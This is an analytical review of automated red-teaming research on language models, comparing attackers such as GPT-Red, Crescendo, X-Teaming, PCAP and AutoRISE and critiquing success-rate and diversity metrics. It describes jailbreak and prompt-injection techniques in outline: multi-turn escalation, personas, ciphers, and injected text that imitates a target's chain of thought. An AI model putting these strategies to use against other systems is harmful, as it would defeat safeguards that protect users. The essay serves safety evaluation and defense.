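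Spreading a request over several turns may still help with some categories of harm. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used trained models to write 10,389 conversations in advance. They found that some categories that look safe in single-prompt tests are much more vulnerable over several turns. These conversations don't adapt to the target, so the benefit here comes from the form of the attack.

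### Hard targets and large budgets

Most of these experiments may have used targets that are too easy to show a benefit from scaffolding. SEMA, which ignores the target's replies, reached 96.8% on GPT-4.1 mini with five attempts per behaviour and 99.7% with 20, which leaves reflection little room to improve the result. Reflection may help only on requests that simple repetition never breaks, or after many more calls.

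Some of the evidence fits this reply. Wallace and colleagues found that the advantage of sequential over independent queries tended to grow with the number of calls. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes an attacker that updates a small set of its weights during the attack, using the target's responses to each request. This attacker beat best-of-N sampling from the same model with frozen weights in every configuration tested, and it succeeded on some hard behaviours where sampling failed. Both methods generated the same number of attacks, but the comparison excludes the computing needed for the updates. This learning lies between reflection and training, and it is possible only when the tester can change the attacker's weights.

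The results on GPT-5 also fit. It was the hardest of MT-JailBench's four main targets and the only one on which X-Teaming beat Crescendo under the strictest conditions. With ten calls, X-Teaming succeeded 25.2% of the time and Crescendo 18.3%, a difference that could be chance, but the gap with 50 calls was too large to be chance.

The Claude results were the opposite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the two hardest targets for CrescendoX, and X-Teaming with one plan almost never broke them, while Crescendo succeeded 21% and 31% of the time. Adding X-Teaming's refiner and controller to Crescendo didn't help on either model. Evidently, planning doesn't help just because a target is difficult. A target may resist one style of planned conversation particularly well, and an attacker with a single plan can't switch to another.

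X-Teaming's gain from a larger budget is also weaker evidence for adaptation than it looks. On GPT-5, five times as many calls raised its success rate from 25.2% to 37.7%. Independent repetition could have raised it to as much as 77%, so the increase could have happened without any improvement between attempts. The sequential-query result remains the best evidence that reflection helps at larger budgets, at least with the detailed feedback that GPT-Red's tool provides.

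### Comparisons that would decide it

The most direct test of reflection would change only the replies the attacker reads. One attacker would see the target's real replies, while the other would see replies from a different conversation about the same request, which would be plausible but wouldn't respond to its own prompts. Both would use the same model, instructions and number of calls. If they succeeded equally often, reflection would be adding nothing. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran a similar test in Adversarial Reasoning by shuffling the rankings, but only on ten behaviours.

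A test of planning would compare an attacker that makes a new plan for each request with one that uses a single good fixed strategy, and would let both restart. MT-JailBench came close to this. The comparison would need to be repeated on targets such as GPT-5 and the Claude models, with budgets from ten calls to several hundred. The results should be reported separately for requests where independent sampling fails, because supporters of scaffolding expect a difference there.

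*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives attackers roughly the same number of target calls by limiting PAIR to one series of five queries and AutoDAN-Turbo to two attempts per round. These limits remove PAIR's many short searches and most of AutoDAN-Turbo's usual attempts. A fair comparison would tune each attacker for its budget.

Attackers that make the same number of calls can also use very different amounts of compute. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) therefore compare prompt-injection attackers at equal compute. Their own attacker, which reworks failed injections using a judge's feedback, needs 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt. Three rivals need between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds, including training. With the same number of attempts, the most compute-intensive rival would use about 24 times as much compute as AutoPI. At equal compute, against an agent built on Qwen3.6 35B, one version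 of AutoPI beat one of the two rivals that train before the attack and lost to the other. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) similarly counts the resources used to choose an attack as well as those used to run it.

The tests would also have to be larger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. With 159 behaviours and success rates near 50%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 points between two independent runs. Detecting a five-point difference would take nearly 1,600 behaviours per attacker. Running both attackers several times on the same behaviours would reduce that number, and would be much easier than writing 1,400 new requests.

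## New failure modes or more instances

An attacker can break more cases than another on the same budget without finding a new failure mode, if the extra cases all share a weakness that plain rewriting had already exposed. Supporters of scaffolding expect plans and strategy libraries to help an attacker find new failure modes. People who credit reasoning, general capability or training expect this to depend on the attacker model itself.

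Success rates alone can't show whether an attacker has found new failure modes or more instances of known ones. According to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), many evaluations place too little emphasis on novelty and coverage, so it is hard to tell a broad improvement in security from overfitting to a familiar set of tests.

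### Wording, reach and kind

The least novel thing an attacker can find is new wording for a known weakness, such as another role-play that works for the same reason as earlier ones. This gives a developer more training data. It is more useful to find that a known strategy breaks a test case or model that had previously withstood attacks, because this shows where a defence is weaker than it looked. The rarest discovery is a new kind of strategy that exposes a failure mode nobody had described, which may require a new defence.

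A ceiling on repetition helps to separate new wording from the other two. Suppose a simple attacker has a 0.1 chance per attempt on half the test cases and no chance on the other half. Its expected success rate after N independent attempts is

ASR@N = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^N)

which gives 33% at 10 attempts, 46% at 25 and just under 50% at 90. Repetition can never pass 50%. If a planning attacker reaches 60% on the same cases, it must have broken at least a fifth of the half where the simple attacker has no chance, so it found something that repetition could not.

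No number of failed attempts can show that the chance of success is exactly zero. When 90 attempts at a case all fail, the chance per attempt could still be about 3%. Even if the hard half had only a 1% chance per attempt, the simple attacker would reach 58% at 25 attempts and 80% at 90. The simple attacker therefore has to run until its curve has clearly flattened. People should also check the remaining cases by hand, because failures that the judge wrongly marks as successes would look exactly like a breakthrough there.

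Passing the ceiling doesn't prove that a strategy is new. The planning attacker may have used a trick that researchers already know but the simple attacker never tries, so someone who knows the literature has to read the attacks. The test can also miss a new kind of attack that works only on easy cases. To catch such attacks, a developer could train the target to resist the known strategies and then rerun the attacks. Any that still work probably depend on a different weakness.

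Few automated systems produce the information these tests need. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out that most such systems record what worked without stating the conditions that made it work. A stored prompt is one instance of a failure, but describing the failure mode requires specifying when the attack should work and when it shouldn't, which further attempts can confirm or refute. The paper's system stores testable claims of this kind instead of prompts or strategies.

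### How diversity measures mislead

Most papers measure variety instead, usually through embeddings, strategy labels or transfer between targets. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so texts with similar meanings score near zero. Averaging this distance over all pairs of attacks gives a diversity score. The pairs should come from the same test case, because attacks on different subjects will be far apart even if they use the same strategy.

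Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how this score changes as an attacker learns. In three training runs, a Qwen2.5 14B attacker earned a reward only for success against a small defender, which was learning too. The untrained attacker succeeded at the first attempt on 0–4% of 26 test behaviours. After 24 updates, it succeeded on 58–81% against the original defender, and within eight attempts it broke all 26. Tava then compared the spread of its attacks with the spread before training:

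retention = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained)

where d_b is the average distance between attacks on behaviour b. Retention fell to between 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37–39%. The attacker's reach and its variety had moved in opposite directions.

Part of that loss comes from attacks getting longer. Long attacks were closer together than short ones even before training, and by the end of training the average attack was up to twice as long. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to 28–32%. Paraphrases cause the opposite error, because two versions of one template can be far enough apart to count as different attacks.

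Strategy labels can disagree with embeddings. Tava's program labeled each successful attack with the closest of seven short descriptions. By the end of one run, 79% of successes were labeled hypothetical framing. In another run, no label covered more than 32%, and four covered at least 17% each. Judged by labels, the attacker in the first run had narrowed far more, but the two attackers' retention scores were almost identical, at 0.64 and 0.62.

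A fixed list of labels can also miss new kinds of strategy. Tava's program had an "other" category for attacks that fit none of its seven descriptions, but none of the roughly 6,000 successes in the paper's summary were assigned to it. An attack that combines several techniques also gets only one label. Letting the attacker name its own strategies creates the reverse problem, because a model can give an old idea a new name.

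Transfer between targets is more informative, since an attack that works on many models probably exploits a weakness they share. AutoRISE's first collection of prompts, developed against moderately defended models, succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini but only 21% on Grok 4 and 23% on Kimi K2.5. The collection developed against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini had much more even success rates of 43.5%, 44.5% and 40.5% on the same three models. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the harder targets forced the coding agent to look for weaknesses common to many models. But the second collection succeeded only 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, so transfer depends on both the attack and how well the new target is defended.

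Chance also affects whether attacks transfer between models. When Gautam and colleagues repeated their tests, only about 29% of successful prompts worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. An attack that fails on a second model might also have failed if repeated on the first, so researchers need to rerun attacks on the original target before claiming they are specific to it.

### Variety that people supplied

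Most scaffolded attackers in the published experiments seem to produce new wording and extend the reach of attacks. The reasoning models in the Hagendorff study wrote thousands of messages but kept returning to the same persuasive approaches. They used flattery or rapport-building in 84.75% of cases, an educational or research setting in 68.56%, a hypothetical situation in 65.67% and dense technical jargon in 44.42%. These approaches largely matched those in the system prompt, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw "little additional creativity" from the attackers.

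The result is weaker evidence about what strategies reasoning models could invent. A model given a list of good strategies has little reason to look for others, and the team didn't reward novelty. But when the team cut the prompt to a short instruction, the attackers no longer seemed able to succeed, so they were not inventing adequate replacements for the listed strategies.

AutoRISE rewarded novelty, but its strategy-library version still stopped becoming more diverse. Its diversity score, the average distance between prompts in a cycle, stayed near 0.40 however many strategies the agent added. Each new strategy made the prompts more novel for one or two cycles, and then they began to resemble recent ones again. A prompt counts as novel if it is sufficiently unlike every prompt from the last three cycles, so an old strategy could return after a longer break and count as new.

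Freedom to rewrite the whole program seems to have added success rather than variety. AutoRISE's overall score gives 60% of its weight to the success rate and 40% to four measures of variety and coverage. Subtracting the part due to success leaves the following, averaged over cycles 18–30:

| What the agent could change | Overall score | Part due to success | Part due to variety and coverage (at most 0.40) |
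|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Numbers and strategy templates | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Anything in the program | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The agent that could not add strategies scored highest on variety and coverage. One of the four measures, the share of harm categories with at least three successes, should have favoured the more successful agents, so their prompts were probably even less varied than the last column suggests. The unrestricted agent wrote eight new ways of combining the original techniques, but these apparently did little to make its attacks more varied, as measured by distance or novelty.

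In AutoRISE's run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the agent turned to ciphers and long series of examples. Its initial program already had techniques based on encoding and worked examples, so the agent adapted known ideas into forms that worked on harder targets. That is valuable to a developer even though the kinds of attack were familiar.

GALA's designers also claim more variety. They ran three trials per request and measured the distance between the successful conversations. Chen and colleagues report scores of 0.23–0.24 on three targets, compared with 0.18–0.19 for GOAT, the rival with the highest success rates. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the scores were:

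| Attacker | ASR | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GALA, no learning | 80% | 0.22 |
| GALA, both kinds of learning | 87% | 0.24 |
| GALA with a weaker model | 51% | 0.22 |
| GOAT | 80% | 0.19 |
| GOAT with a weaker model | 34% | 0.10 |

Learning between conversations added only 0.02 to the variety score. The version without it was still slightly more varied than GOAT, which started with the same tactics and had the same success rate, so planning each turn from a structured record may help a little. The difference looks much larger with the weaker model, where GALA kept its variety and GOAT lost nearly half. But the score compares pairs of successes on the same request, and an attacker that succeeds on a third of requests produces few pairs.

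Chen and colleagues describe one tactic GALA discovered, asking the target to answer more bluntly and leave out disclaimers, as fundamentally new. They describe another, presenting the request as a private conversation between colleagues, as a new variety of an existing category. Both are new only relative to the six categories GALA started with, which came from a taxonomy of human red-teaming. Even the "fundamentally new" tactic closely resembles one of those categories, output format, which the attacker uses to get round disclaimers in one of the paper's examples.

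### Giving the attacker a persona

Persona-conditioned adversarial prompting (PCAP) tries to create variety by changing who the attacker pretends to be. Morasso and colleagues built it on TAP's tree search:

1. A language model creates six personas, each with a background, a level of expertise and a way of behaving.
2. Another model restates the harmful request as something that persona might want.
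3. The program gives each persona descriptions and examples of two strategies from a list of twelve.
4. Each persona runs its own tree search, in parallel with the others, until one succeeds or all run out of rounds.

The team attacked GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 50 requests. The last column of the table shows the number of successful prompts divided by the number of queries.

| Attacker model | ASR, TAP to PCAP | Successful prompts per request | Successful prompts per 100 queries |
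|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% to 97.3% | 0.72 to 2.98 | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% to 98.7% | 1.05 to 1.98 | 2.8 to 1.2 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% to 98.0% | 0.43 to 2.41 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% to 100% | 1.24 to 4.18 | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% to 99.3% | 0.79 to 2.49 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

The paper's abstract claims that PCAP produces "2-6× more diverse prompts", but that figure is the growth in successful prompts per request, which doesn't measure how different the prompts are. The comparison also favours six parallel searches over one, because a single TAP search stops at its first success. Per query, the change in successful prompts ranges from a nearly threefold gain to a loss of more than half.

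PCAP may not pass the ceiling test either. If all requests were equally hard, six independent TAP searches with Llama would succeed on over 99% of them, slightly more than PCAP did. A better sign that the attacker reached new cases is that, in an ablation, adding the strategy descriptions without the personas raised Llama's success rate by 34.7 points, to about 92%. Plain TAP could match that only with three or more searches per request. Adding only the personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts. The attacker reached more cases largely because people gave it more strategies.

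The team found that TAP relied heavily on role-play, whereas PCAP's successes were spread more evenly over the list of strategies. Some of PCAP's evenness comes from its design, which assigns strategies from that list at random. The similarity between PCAP's prompts for the same request averaged 0.62–0.67, but the team gives no figure for TAP, so readers can't tell whether PCAP's personas made its prompts more varied.

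Retraining a model on a collection of successful attacks gives a rough idea of how much the collection covers. Morasso and colleagues trained three small models on 300 successful PCAP prompts. The share of adversarial HarmBench prompts that the models detected rose from 26–36% to 96–100%. When PCAP attacked the retrained models, its success rate on one of them, Granite 3.3 8B, fell from 100% to 34% with the same model attacking. On Llama 3.1 8B it barely fell, although the attackers needed two to four times as many queries. A model can therefore learn to recognise almost every attack in a fixed set and still be vulnerable to an attacker that keeps searching with the same strategies.

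### Why rewards for success narrow the search

The reward seems to cause the loss of variety in training. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared an attacker whose defender kept learning with one whose defender stayed fixed. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the fixed defender had kept 50% of its original spread, compared with 89% for the attacker facing the learning defender. Each condition was run only once, so the difference could be partly luck, but it agrees with what OpenAI saw when it trained attackers against a fixed defender.

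The follow-up also traces how the narrowing happens. From the start, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. New attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10–15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. Imitating earlier successes therefore raises the success rate, so an attacker rewarded only for success will do more of it. A changing defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

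Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, had earlier reported the same collapse when training attackers and defenders together with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with others at the same request. Their attackers still worked well on defenders and goals not seen in training, despite the narrow range of their attacks. Two recent techniques for preserving variety during GRPO training did not solve the problem. The team warns that a defender trained on such narrow attacks may be less robust to unfamiliar ones.

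Optimising only for success rate can therefore make it harder for a red team to find new failure modes. This also applies to scaffolds. AutoRISE's agent never changed its weights, but it kept edits that raised a score based mostly on success, and its most successful versions scored lower on variety.

### A new kind of prompt injection

GPT-Red is the strongest evidence that an automated attacker can go beyond known strategies. During training, it began planting text that imitates the target's own chain of thought. Wallace and colleagues say this attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red discovered it. They report that it works reliably on a wide range of models and that GPT-Red has since produced many variations.

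A comparison of two OpenAI models comes close to the retraining test for a new failure mode. GPT-5.1 had substantial training in putting higher-priority instructions first, but none on attacks from a strong automated attacker. In OpenAI's direct-injection tests, it resisted 5.2% of imitated-reasoning attacks, whereas GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1's training against older injections evidently didn't protect it from this one, as one would expect if the new attack exploited a different weakness. GPT-Red wrote the test attacks, and a strong attacker's best work might beat an older model anyway, but it is hard to explain a resistance rate of 5.2% by better wording alone.

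Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers discovered the same attack at about the same time. GPT-Red's discovery was still real, since the strategy was not yet in the literature for it to copy. But the parallel discovery suggests that developers would soon have learned about the weakness without GPT-Red. The main benefits of automation here may have been speed and a large supply of variations to train on.

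In a controlled experiment, simple attempts to override instructions came early in training, and stronger, more complex attacks such as imitated reasoning emerged only after the defender had learned to resist the simple ones. This supports the view that new kinds of attack come from practice against an improving opponent, especially since the attacker was not given a library that included imitated reasoning. To confirm that training was necessary, one would have to give untrained GPT-5.5 the same query tool and a very large budget, and see whether it found the same strategy.

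Wallace and colleagues also offer evidence that the attacks vary. They trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they interpret as a sign that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. This is plausible, because training against a single defender had often led to mode collapse. But an attack can also fail to transfer by chance or because the second target is stronger, and two attacks that exploit different quirks of wording may still belong to the same failure mode.

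The broader claim, that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse even within one scenario, is based on the team's own reading of the attacks, not a measured score. Wallace and colleagues describe one kind of attack as new, and it came from a training run about as large as the reinforcement learning for a production model. OpenAI may have found others that it has not published. On the public evidence, an automated attacker can find new kinds of attack but rarely does, and GPT-Red's great advantage over earlier systems is its reach.

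### What held-out attacks imply

Training a model on one set of attacks and testing it on another gives some idea of how many separate weaknesses the attacks exploit. Training on a few attacks would stop nearly all of them if they shared one weakness, but would not protect the model from the rest if each exploited a different one.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 fall in between. The team held back several groups of indirect prompt injections:

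- the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, ranked by how often they had worked, while the weaker half went into training
- one dataset of tasks from each area, such as web search
- all the tasks in which an agent works on software

During training, GPT-5.6's resistance to the held-out attacks rose to between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the group. Many of these attacks therefore seem to exploit the same weaknesses as the ones it trained on. This means that a developer doesn't need an example of every attack, and that a count of GPT-Red's successes greatly overstates the number of failure modes behind them.

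The remaining 11–50% is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from weaknesses that the training attacks did not exploit. Some may come from stronger versions of familiar attacks, because the team reserved the strongest ones for the test. Grading errors also prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests. GPT-5.6 also had other safety training, so shared weaknesses may not account for all of the improvement.

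More importantly, most of these held-out groups differ from the training data in setting or difficulty rather than strategy. An attack on a software agent may be new to GPT-5.6 only because of where the text appears. To test for separate failure modes, a developer could train on every kind of strategy except one, such as imitated reasoning, measure resistance to that one, and repeat this for each kind. High resistance would suggest that the omitted strategy is a variation on the others.

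The team found similar evidence of shared weaknesses in older models. When it replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT versions that weren't used in that training, the attacks still worked, and on earlier GPT-5 models they worked up to nearly twice as often.

### What people find that programs miss

In older comparisons, people clearly succeeded on cases where automated attackers failed. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) quotes a review that gives figures from a study of human red-teamers, evidently the 2024 study by Li and colleagues that supplied GALA's starting tactics. The red-teamers attacked models protected by three experimental defences on HarmBench. The automated column counts a case as broken if any of several attacks succeeded.

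| Defence | Human red-teamers | Automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

The automated figure pools several methods, so it is a rough ceiling for automated attacks, and people exceeded it by a wide margin. In at least 65% of the LAT cases, people must have succeeded where every automated attack failed. They broke more cases, but not necessarily with a new kind of strategy. People could build up a request over several turns, while most automated attacks of the time used a single message. Later attackers such as GOAT and X-Teaming have automated much of that advantage, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

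Automated search also missed some strategies that people had found. AutoDAN-Turbo still gained a few points from strategies in academic papers after its own search had stopped finding new ones. In Kritz and colleagues' experiments against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, human-written strategies helped every attacker, including the reasoning models, although extra attempts may explain part of that gain.

GPT-Red, which had better access to the target, has overtaken human attackers on success rate, but not clearly on the kinds of attack it finds. Wallace and colleagues' caution about what people may still find applies to scenarios as well as attacks, since the competition's organisers supplied the scenarios in their comparison. A person can notice that an agent reads calendar invitations and that nobody has tested them, whereas GPT-Red's program normally gives it both the place to attack and the goal.

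Some human attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions still worked on GPT-5.6 after it had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. They may exploit weaknesses that GPT-Red missed, or they may be better versions of attacks it had found. Sorting them by strategy and comparing them with GPT-Red's attacks would be more informative than another comparison of success rates.

Human collections can be repetitive too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers at government institutes and in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Nineteen of the 28 rely on ciphers. The researchers chose the collection, so this proportion doesn't show how often people use ciphers in general. But counting the 28 jailbreaks as 28 failure modes would be a mistake, as it would be with automated attacks.
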